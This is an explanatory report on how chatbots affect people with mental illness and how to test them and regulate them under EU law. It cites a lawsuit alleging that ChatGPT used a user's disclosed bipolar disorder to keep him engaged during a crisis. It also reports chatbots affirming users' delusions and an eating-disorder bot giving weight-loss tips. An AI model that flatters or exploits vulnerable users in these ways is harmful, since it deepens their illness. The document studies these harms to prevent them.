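Michael Lines told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder and which drugs he took. His lawyers claim that it used this information to keep him engaged during a crisis in which he attempted suicide (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*). OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek help in the real world (Dunya News, 2026, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*). If his lawyers are right, this would be a clear example of exploitation in effect, because the replies would have used an illness he had disclosed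 to keep him engaged.

Mental illness can also cause heavy chatbot use. A person entering a manic episode, for example, may write to a chatbot all night. Researchers could test this with dated logs by checking whether sleepless nights and odd beliefs came before the heavy use, and whether the user or the chatbot introduced each new part of the delusion.

Drug-safety researchers also check whether a side effect stops when the patient stops taking a drug and returns when they restart it. The case of the woman who believed she was talking to her brother does not clearly pass this test. Her delusions returned while she was still using chatbots, but her medicines had changed at the same time, so the chatbot may not have contributed to the relapse.

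On this evidence, chatbots probably worsen some people's delusions. In the logs, chatbots agreed with delusions and added to them, and several models did the same in tests with simulated patients. There is much less evidence that chatbots can cause psychosis in people who were not already prone to it. That distinction may matter little to a patient who loses their job because a chatbot worsened a mild episode that would otherwise have passed in a week.

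### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. It published the figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people

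0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people

These people were at risk, but ChatGPT did not necessarily harm them. A woman who writes about suicide is included whether the reply persuades her to ring her sister or makes her feel worse. If ChatGPT harmed 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week, but the true share could be far lower or higher, and ChatGPT may help many more people than it harms. Adding up the weekly totals would not give the number of people at risk in a year, because the same person may appear in many of them.

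The estimates lack a comparison group of similar people who did not use ChatGPT that week. Surveys suggest that about 1.5% of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year. Suppose each of them is actively planning in five weeks of the year. The share in an average week would then be:

1.5% × 5 ÷ 52 = 0.14%

That is almost the same as OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, which is therefore roughly what we might see if ChatGPT had no effect. But the five weeks are invented, and many people planning suicide never mention it to a chatbot. The comparison shows only that we cannot tell from OpenAI's figure whether ChatGPT increases the risk.

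Detection errors matter too, because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. It could also miss many people who hide their symptoms. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the numbers.

Such a large user base also makes individual deaths hard to interpret. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among 800 million people with that average risk, about 72,000 would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year, but nobody could tell which ones by reading about individual cases.

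### Trials that found a benefit

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide psychological treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them, chosen at random, access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

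| Condition | Fall in symptom score, Therabot | Fall in symptom score, waiting list | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 points | 2.6 points | 0.85–0.90 |
| Generalised anxiety | 2.3 points | 0.1 points | 0.79–0.84 |
| Risk of an eating disorder | 9.8 points | 1.7 points | 0.63–0.82 |

The scores are from the end of the four weeks, and each condition has its own scale. The effect size is the difference between the groups relative to how much people's scores normally vary, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The ranges cover the results at four weeks and at a follow-up four weeks later.

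People used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. These are impressive results for a programme that costs little to run. But participants knew which group they were in, and a waiting list is a weak comparison because people who expect treatment later may put off seeking help elsewhere. By eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points, more than half as much, in the waiting-list group.

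*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) reports a trial in Ukraine with a tougher comparison, sessions with a therapist three times a week. The trial randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in active war zones to these sessions or to a chatbot called Friend. Anxiety fell by 45–50% in the therapy group and by 30–35% in the chatbot group, but many people in a war zone cannot see a therapist that often. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway.

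### Why trials and products give different results

The Therabot team excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and many of the lawsuits concern such people. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant mentioning suicide, and 13 times to correct a bad reply. At that rate of 28 interventions for 106 people, a service with a million similar users would need about 264,000. A consumer chatbot usually has nobody reading the conversations.

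A trial of this size can also miss rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 500, the chance of seeing no case among 106 people would be:

(1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁶ ≈ 0.81

Four out of five such trials would find no serious harm, even though the same chatbot would seriously harm 2,000 people if a million used it. The average user could still be better off. Trials measure that average improvement, while lawsuits concern the few people who fared worst.

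A chatbot's purpose also matters. Therabot's developers trained it on therapeutic conversations they wrote with clinicians, and the trial lasted weeks. GPT-4o was a general assistant that people could use all night, for years. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a friendlier general chatbot for a month made no detectable difference to people's emotional health. Therabot's success is a good reason to develop and test similar treatments, but it doesn't show that other chatbots have the same effect.

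A product may change even after its own successful trial. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, originally chose from replies that people had written. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of Tessa with 700 women at high risk. After three months, worries about weight and shape had fallen slightly more among women given Tessa than among those on a waiting list (effect size about 0.2).

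The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered Tessa on its website. In 2023, the charity announced it would close its human-staffed helpline. That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her tips on losing weight and counting calories. This is common advice for overweight people, but it can be dangerous for someone with anorexia. NEDA quickly took the chatbot down. The company that ran Tessa had added generative AI to its system, and NEDA said it had not known about the change. The women in the trial had used the scripted version, so the trial's results did not apply to the version Maxwell tried.

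## How to test whether a chatbot harms vulnerable patients more than others

Lawsuits and case reports describe people who have already come to harm. To find a danger earlier, somebody has to look for it on purpose, and a list of single medical questions will miss much of it. A better test compares vulnerable users with otherwise similar users, in six steps:

1. Choose the vulnerabilities and the users' aims with clinicians.
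2. Write pairs of user profiles that differ only in the vulnerability.
3. Hold conversations as long as real ones.
4. Score every reply, and then the whole conversation.
5. Check the scorer against clinicians.
6. Report the risk difference and how uncertain it is.

### Choosing whom to simulate

Clinicians know of vulnerable patients whom an engineer inventing test users would probably overlook, such as those who hide a plan to die. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, had a panel of clinicians agree on the ways patients' behaviour can make a medical chat unsafe. They used a Delphi process, in which experts rate a list separately, see the group's ratings and then rate a revised list. Sixteen clinicians took part in the first round and thirteen in the second.

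The final list has 21 risks. For example, patients may play down an emergency, hide a suicidal crisis behind an ordinary complaint, or press for quick reassurance while resisting a proper assessment. After the first round, the researchers added one more risk, that patients may not mention drinking or drug use because they are ashamed. A separate panel of mental health experts agreed on 18 skills a chatbot needs, such as noticing that it is replacing the user's friends.

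A tester can combine these behaviours with particular illnesses and aims. A man with chest pain who wants permission to stay at home tests the chatbot differently from a man with the same pain who wants to find the nearest hospital. Most single-question benchmarks don't give the user an aim.

### Writing matched profiles

Suppose two 34-year-old women have the same job, medical history and flutter in the chest after coffee, but only one has health anxiety. If the chatbot harms her more often over many conversations, her anxiety is the only explanation apart from chance. The drug advertising experiment similarly gave models each case with and without an ad. But in SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues gave their healthy users less risky requests, so illness was not the only difference.

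The tester must also decide how much of the vulnerability to reveal to the chatbot. If both women send identical messages, the chatbot cannot tell them apart, so any difference in risk must come from the same replies being worse for one of them. If the anxious woman mentions her anxiety, the chatbot can adapt to it, for better or worse. Running each pair both ways shows whether the chatbot treats people worse when their messages suggest they are fragile, as happened in the experiment with gullible simulated users.

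The scorer needs information about the user's vulnerability. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. A model judge scored each answer once without information about the user and once with a profile written by a health or finance professional. For highly vulnerable users, scores fell from 5 out of 7 (safe) without the profile to 3 (somewhat unsafe) with it. A gap remained even when the question included up to five facts about the user.

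A benchmark based on an average user would therefore overrate these answers for the people most at risk. The size of the drop in scores is uncertain, because the researchers did not formally compare the judge's ratings with human ratings, and the judge may mark down almost any answer when the user is described as "highly vulnerable".

### A matched test of health literacy

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, tested a chatbot that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. Each simulated patient had three profiles:

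- a medical profile, with about eight facts drawn from patterns in the health records of 58,446 Americans with major depression;
- a linguistic profile, which set the patient's health literacy as limited, functional or proficient, or imitated the speech of someone with depression or health anxiety;
- a behavioural profile, which made the patient cooperative, distracted or hostile.

The team could therefore keep a patient's medical facts the same and change only how the patient talked. A patient with proficient literacy might report taking 20 mg of fluoxetine daily, while one with limited literacy might mention "my morning pill". The team ran 500 conversations in total.

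The chatbot converts each thing the patient mentions into a standard medical term and passes only its top-ranked match to the part that chooses a drug. It ranked the right term first for 81.9% of the facts from patients with proficient literacy, 69.6% with functional literacy and 47.6% with limited literacy. As a difference in error rates, that is:

52.4% − 18.1% = 34.3 percentage points

The recommendations were also worse for patients with limited literacy, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.73 for proficient patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A benchmark written in polished medical language would have shown only the higher score.

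Overall, the right term was among the chatbot's top 20 candidates for 80.2% of facts but came first for only 65.9%. A follow-up question might therefore fix many of the errors, just as a doctor would have to ask which morning pill the patient meant. Two important limits of the test are that GPT-4.1 ran both the patients and the chatbot, and that the team has not yet compared the simulated patients with real ones.

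### Making conversations long enough

Many medical benchmarks put all the relevant facts in one message, so they cannot show whether a chatbot would have asked for them. Schmidgall and colleagues built a patient simulator that reveals some facts freely, others only in answer to a direct question, and the most sensitive only once the chatbot has earned some trust. The simulator updates the patient's mood and honesty after each reply, so the patient may deny suicidal thoughts if asked about them bluntly in the second message.

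The team trained a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on these simulated interviews and compared it with the untrained version on 256 difficult cases based on the two expert lists. The untrained model under-triaged 30.5% of the cases and the trained one 12.9%. Many of the remaining failures were omissions, in which the patient hid a crisis behind a physical complaint and the chatbot never asked the question that would have revealed it. A filter that scans replies for dangerous content cannot catch these omissions, because the replies contain nothing dangerous.

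This study compared two versions of a model, so it does not measure how risk differs between groups of patients. A tester could measure that difference by rerunning each case with a patient who has the same crisis but mentions it freely.

Some harms develop only over several conversations or a very long one. The woman with Alzheimer's disease who took three blood-pressure tablets opened a new conversation each time, so a test of her case would need several conversations over one evening, first with the chatbot's memory switched on and then with it off. Some people exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, so a test should include a few conversations of that length, even if most are short.

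### Scoring every reply

Scoring each reply shows where a conversation first went wrong and whether the chatbot recovered. Scoring the whole conversation catches harm that builds up over many replies, such as reassuring a patient about the same mole forty times. An average of the reply scores can miss both, because one reply that describes a suicide method barely changes the average when the other nineteen are good.

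VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, bases its rating on the chatbot's worst behaviour. A judge model rates each conversation on five questions, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The judge model rated half of them as having a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

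### Checking the scorer against clinicians

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of test replies, so most large tests use a model as the judge. Bentley and colleagues checked their model judge by having three clinicians rate each of the 90 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. That is good agreement, but the four models they tried as judges matched only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm.

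Clinicians do not always agree this well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about those on attention deficit disorder.

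The psychiatrists disagreed because they interpreted the criterion differently, not because they were careless. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 for respecting the limits of an AI, because few of them reminded the user that they came from an AI. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help and often gave the same replies a 4, so averaging the two scores gives a 3 that reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

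The clinicians in the VERA-MH study probably agreed more because they filled in a form with 30 specific items instead of judging overall quality. They also worked for the same company and received feedback between batches. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. Before scoring starts, a panel should settle questions such as whether a chatbot must keep identifying itself as an AI. Otherwise, it should report the results under each standard.

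### What model judges miss

Model judges are cheap to run and consistent. When Bentley and colleagues had each judge rate the same conversations five times, the ratings hardly changed. But consistent ratings can still be wrong. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that model judges' ratings broadly followed human ratings but were systematically higher.

A judge model may also miss the same problems as the chatbot it is judging, especially if both come from the same company. Schmidgall and colleagues used a Gemini model to score their Gemini chatbot during training and again in the main simulated test, where training raised the score by 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a GPT model judged the same test, training still raised the score, but by 0.165, more than a third less.

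Bentley and colleagues therefore advise against letting a model judge itself and suggest combining the judgments of several models. But in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested replies to users with psychosis, a single judge did slightly better than a group. Models trained on similar human ratings may all rate a warm reply as good care when it is not.

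Some errors are hard for people to spot too. Shawon and colleagues planted subtle mistakes in their simulated patients' medical facts, such as "prehypertension" instead of "hypertension". On these facts, the judge's agreement with people fell from 0.78 to 0.24, and the two human annotators' agreement with each other fell from 0.73 to 0.30.

Missed harm can distort the risk difference or erase it. Suppose a chatbot harms 10% of vulnerable users and 5% of others:

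| Judge | Vulnerable users | Other users | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses nothing | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Misses a fifth of the harm in both groups | 8% | 4% | 4 points |
| Misses half the harm to vulnerable users only | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

The last judge is quite plausible, since reassuring someone with OCD looks like kindness. Clinicians should therefore check a judge's accuracy separately for each group rather than rely on one overall figure.

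### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a chatbot gets through 300 conversations without a harmful reply. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a chatbot has no failures in 300 test conversations, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. When there are no failures, testers can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of conversations. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million conversations. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 conversations with no failures.

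Comparing two groups takes more conversations than most people expect. Suppose the true failure rate is 8% for vulnerable users and 5% for others, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

Here 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the desired power. If a test of this size found harm rates of exactly 8% and 5%, the risk difference would be 3 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 5.1. Rarer harms require many more conversations, about 23,500 in each group to tell 0.2% from 0.1%.

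Matched pairs can reduce the number of conversations needed, because they remove differences between cases. But the formula assumes that every conversation is independent, so it overstates how much information is added by repeating the same case. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people in their Oxford trial with simulated users, they ran each of 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times. In 26 of the 30, the simulated user chose the right level of urgency either every time or never, so the 300 conversations provided little more information than 30 would have.

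Conversations that use the same profile tend to have similar results, so the tester needs a larger sample. If each profile supplies ten conversations whose results have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many conversations as if they were all independent, or about 2,950 in each group. Writing more profiles is usually a better use of money than repeating the same ones.

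### Where simulated patients fall short

Simulated patients tend to be too articulate and too much alike. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which they were predictable, cooperative and well organised. Similarly, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), teachers who tutored simulated students noticed that the students used complex language whatever their supposed level.

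Testing with simulated users makes chatbots look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a customer-service chatbot succeeded with 63.6% of real people but with up to 77.8% of simulated ones, who volunteered everything at the start and never lost their temper. Bean and colleagues' simulated users identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for real people using the same chatbots. How hard simulated users found a scenario also barely predicted how hard real people would find it.

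Simulators may be least accurate for the groups a tester most wants to study. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulation was worst at predicting results for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated how openly each simulated user talked about suicide, and their ratings matched the simulated user's instructions only 36.5% of the time. If a simulated patient who is supposed to hide a crisis reveals it, the test becomes too easy for the chatbot and the measured risk difference probably shrinks.

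Schmidgall and colleagues measured how much simulation can distort a result. They had psychiatrists play the patients in 60 of their cases and other psychiatrists grade the transcripts. Training improved the chatbot by 0.71 on a standardised scale in this test, compared with 2.11 when the same cases used simulated patients and a model judge. The two methods agreed on the direction of change in every clinical category, but the simulated results barely predicted which cases had improved most. Simulation is therefore better suited to identifying the safer version of a chatbot than to estimating the size of the difference.

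Testers can reduce these problems by using several different models to simulate the users and by asking people who have had the illness whether the messages sound realistic. They should also include simulated patients who send a very short message with a typo and then stop replying.

### Testing the product people actually use

A test that connects directly to a model, as SIM-VAIL does, leaves out whatever the app adds, which can include web search, advertisements, filters and memory. The required answer format can also affect the results, as the dispute over lettered answers in the ChatGPT Health study showed. The final test should therefore run through the same app and subscription tier that patients use, although companies often make this hard for outsiders to automate.

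The result also goes out of date quickly, as the changes to GPT-4o and Tessa showed. A report should give the test date and the chatbot version, and the developer should repeat the test after every significant change. Some profiles need to stay secret, because a developer could train a model to pass the test on published profiles without making it safer for anyone else.

### What simulation cannot answer

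Simulation is one of four methods, and each answers a different question:

| Method | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | Can the chatbot treat vulnerable users worse, and under what conditions? | How often this happens, or whether it makes anyone ill |
| Review of real conversations | How often do harmful replies occur in ordinary use? | What the person did afterwards, or would have done without the chatbot |
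| Trials with people | Does the chatbot change people's decisions or health on average? | Rare harms, and harms to people the trial excluded |
| Incident monitoring | Which serious harms did nobody think to test for? | How common they are, because nobody counts the safe conversations |

The methods work best together. Few testers would have invented a man who replaced his table salt with bromide, but anyone can write a profile based on him now that doctors have reported the case. A review of real conversations could then show how often people ask similar questions. Starting with a trial makes little sense, because it is slow and expensive and could expose patients to a fault that a simulation would have revealed in an afternoon.

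### Testing on people who are ill

The main reason to use simulated patients is that it would be wrong to recruit suicidal people and try to provoke a chatbot into encouraging suicide. Schmidgall and colleagues had psychiatrists play the patients, partly to avoid exposing real ones to an unproven system, and Bean and colleagues used written scenarios for a similar reason. However, a psychiatrist may act out a textbook version of an illness.

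Permanently excluding ill people from research would also be unfair to them, because they already use these products and, without studies, take the same risks unmonitored. Bean and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic conditions once a chatbot succeeds in written scenarios. After testing with simulated patients and actors, a team could recruit people who have recovered from an illness, then people with mild symptoms, and only then people who are seriously ill.

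In the later stages, participants should keep their usual care, and a clinician should read the conversations soon enough to step in, as the Therabot team did. The researchers should decide in advance which results would lead them to stop the trial. Participants whose judgement comes and goes should get more than one chance to say no to taking part.

Reviewing stored conversations carries less physical risk, but it intrudes on people who may have written things they have told nobody else. Reviewers should remove names and ask permission where they can. They also need a plan for when a message shows that someone is in danger now, because they can't help a person they have no way to identify. The work can be hard on the reviewers too. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians access to mental health support, even though every suicidal patient in the study was simulated.

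## What the law forbids and when a chatbot counts as a medical device

A chatbot is not illegal just because a test shows that it harms depressed users more often than others. The European Union bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities, whatever the product is for. Medical-device laws require evidence of safety before sale, but only for products with a medical purpose. A company can often avoid these laws by not claiming such a purpose.

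### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article forbids anyone to sell, supply or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

- the system exploits a vulnerability that a person has because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation;
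- the aim or the effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour;
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these conditions, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean. The distortion has to be substantial, but it does not have to be intended. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Brief and reversible effects count for less, unless they happen often.

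One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities. It exploits their "limited intellectual capacities" to sell them expensive medical products or steer them towards harmful behaviour. The wording is clumsy, since many people with a mental illness have no intellectual limitation, but the example leaves little doubt that health chatbots can fall under the ban.

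The obsessive patient with the mole is a harder case. Obsessive-compulsive disorder usually lasts for years, so it probably counts as a disability. Asking the same question forty times in a night is a substantial change in behaviour, and the lost sleep and worsening illness could add up to significant harm. The company would reply that its chatbot isn't exploiting anyone, since it reassures all users in the same way.

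The guidelines discuss a similar defence in connection with poverty. If biased training data makes a system treat poor people worse by accident, the provider is not automatically exploiting them. But a provider that knows about unlawful discrimination and the serious harm likely to follow, and does nothing, should count as exploiting them. A court might not extend this reasoning to illness, but if it did, a measured difference in risk would be evidence of what the company knew. Refusing to test would be a poor defence, since the Commission also considers what harm the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

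### Where lawful persuasion ends

The law allows chatbots to persuade people. The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its purpose, accurate, and respectful of a person's freedom to choose. Manipulation usually works covertly and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising is not exploitation in itself, even when AI personalises it.

In the Commission's examples, whether a chatbot is allowed depends largely on the harm it is likely to cause. A chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit is large. A companion chatbot may be designed to seem human and hold people's attention, provided it isn't likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. In the British trial of friendlier chatbots, the average increase in attachment was probably too small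 to count as significant harm. A housebound patient who stopped seeing friends because of a companion chatbot would have a stronger case for significant harm.

The guidelines also describe a shop that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, which the Commission calls manipulation. This closely resembles the case of the widow who saw an advertisement for a supplement subscription after her most desperate message. But Article 5(1)(b) may not protect her, because grief is not among the vulnerabilities it lists.

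### Whether illness counts as a listed vulnerability

Illness is not on the list either, so an ill person has to qualify through age, disability or social and economic situation. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, but left the three listed vulnerabilities unchanged.

The guidelines define disability as a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, keeps a person from taking a full part in society. Depression that has come back several times probably meets this definition, but a first episode that began three weeks ago may not, even if the person is in more danger now than a patient with a long history.

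The best argument for covering illness comes from employment law. In *HK Danmark* (2013), the Court of Justice held that an illness can be a disability if it causes a long-term limitation, whether or not it is curable. On that reasoning, a woman whose cancer treatment has left her exhausted for a year would probably be protected, but a woman waiting for a biopsy result probably would not, although she may be just as frightened and easy to influence.

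Illness can also change someone's economic situation. The European Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as an economic situation the law covers, so a cancer patient who has lost her job could qualify for protection on that ground. But the chatbot would have to exploit a vulnerability that came from her poverty. Selling her a false cure by exploiting her fear of dying would not meet that requirement, even if she were in debt.

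Grief is the vulnerability least likely to fall within the social and economic category. The Commission excludes "grievances or loneliness" from that category because anyone may experience them, and anyone may also experience bereavement.

Adding acute illness to the list would cover people whom the present wording leaves out for no good medical reason. There is a reasonable case for keeping the list short, because almost everyone is sometimes ill or sad and developers need to know whom they must protect. If every low mood counted, a cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings. But adding acute illness would place little burden on honest developers, because the ban already requires a substantial distortion of behaviour and significant harm, which would exclude ordinary advice to somebody with a cold.

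Other EU rules fill part of the gap. Article 5(1)(a) protects everybody from subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and the Commission suggests it could cover the exploitation of loneliness. But it would be hard to apply to a chatbot that merely agrees with a grieving man. Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive selling even when it causes no significant harm. The General Product Safety Regulation applies to consumer products that have no specific rules of their own, and it covers risks to both mental and physical health.

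### How intended purpose makes a chatbot a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product's status depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer declares in the label, instructions and advertising. The same wooden stick can hold an ice lolly or press down a patient's tongue, but it is a medical device only if it is sold for examinations. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, use this comparison to explain why different legal requirements can apply to two nearly identical chatbots.

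Devices fall into four classes according to risk. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products, has to be involved:

| Class | Example | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | General-purpose chatbot | None under device law |
| I | Fertility calculator that uses a proven formula | The manufacturer certifies it |
| IIa | Software that lists cancer treatments suited to a patient's history | A notified body reviews some of the documents |
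| IIb | App that detects an abnormal heartbeat and contacts clinicians | A notified body does a wider review with audits |
| III | Image analysis that decides treatment for an acute stroke | A notified body does a full review with audits |

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a mistake could seriously worsen someone's health, and Class III if a mistake could kill or do irreversible damage. A chatbot that advised patients on whether chest pain was an emergency could therefore fall into one of the two highest classes.

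Few chatbots have gone through this process. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which had approval from European, American or Australian regulators in September 2024. Yet 59% presented themselves as medical experts, for example with "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name. However, Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that supports decisions about diagnosis and treatment, has since obtained Class IIb status. It looks up its answers in a controlled collection of documents, which makes them easier to check than answers a language model generates freely.

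### What changed the legal result for a stroke chatbot

Marsfeldt and colleagues analysed a planned chatbot for people going home after a stroke. It would answer questions, monitor recovery and encourage patients to follow medical advice. Two specialists in human–computer interaction listed alternative designs and judged how EU law would treat each. Four legal scholars then corrected their analysis over three rounds, until everyone agreed. No regulator ruled on any of the designs, so their conclusions are informed predictions.

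Small changes in what the chatbot told patients could change its status:

| Feature | Probably not a device | Probably a device |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Explains what aphasia, a loss of language, is | Answers whether a patient can drink wine with their stroke medicine |
| Warning signs | Lists the signs of a stroke | Assesses a user's own signs and advises emergency care |
| Medicine times | Shows the time in the patient's record | Tells the patient that the time they planned is wrong |
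| Unprompted advice | Gives everybody the same tip about staying active | Reminds a user about medicine because of their high blood pressure |

Whether a chatbot counts as a device also depends on its setting. If a hospital gives stroke patients a chatbot when they go home, it is probably a device even if it provides only general information. The same chatbot may not be a device if it is offered in an app store with no claims about stroke. Regulators also judge a product by its overall function, so one stray diagnosis would not make a general chatbot a device, although regularly diagnosing users might.

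The right-hand column of the table contains most of the answers a patient would want. Someone whose face has started to droop needs to hear that they may be having a stroke and should call an ambulance. A company that wants to stay outside device law has a reason to make its chatbot less specific, which could make it less safe. Marsfeldt and colleagues note that a general suggestion to see a clinician does not make a chatbot a device, but this may not persuade a patient who hopes to avoid hospital.

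Suicide safeguards create a similar problem. If a chatbot asks patients a standard question about thoughts of self-harm, showing a crisis line number afterwards would generally not make it a device. Automatically alerting a clinician probably would, at Class IIb, and providing crisis counselling could put it in Class III. Ignoring the answer could expose the company to a claim for failing to prevent foreseeable harm. The stricter classes make sense because a patient could die if an alert fails, but some developers will show only the phone number to avoid them.

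The study also compared acceptable encouragement with manipulation. A chatbot could remind a patient about hand exercises and ask whether they want to start now or later, but telling the patient "you are failing your family" would exploit guilt. Marsfeldt and colleagues warn that such pressure could bring a chatbot under the AI Act's ban. Their warning goes a little too far for this example, because the ban also requires significant harm, and hand exercises are good for the patient. Using the same guilt to sell a useless device, or to make an exhausted patient overexert themselves, would be much more likely to break the law.

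### Which AI Act duties apply now

The AI Act has come into effect in stages. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed some of the most important duties for medical products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

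| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell users they are talking to an AI, and enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| 2 August 2028 | The full high-risk rules for AI in medical devices |

A chatbot that needs a notified body's approval under device law automatically counts as high-risk AI. Device law already applies, and from August 2028 the chatbot's maker will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Industry groups asked for medical devices to be exempt from these requirements, but EU lawmakers refused, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The Commission has separately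 proposed making device law the main framework, so the arrangement may change again before 2028.

The duty to identify the chatbot as an AI could help patients with impaired memory or judgement. Companies can skip the notice only when it is obvious that the chatbot is an AI, and they have to take age and disability into account if the product is meant for people who are vulnerable for those reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, users who are distressed or becoming attached may need repeated reminders under the Commission's guidance, as well as a notice at the start.

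According to the same website, a general-purpose assistant can break the ban on exploitation even if its maker never intended it for therapy, because Article 5(1)(b) refers to effects and does not mention intended purpose. The EU's AI Office would usually enforce the ban for products such as ChatGPT. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus gives this office exclusive authority over systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model.

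### Wellness products and devices in the United States

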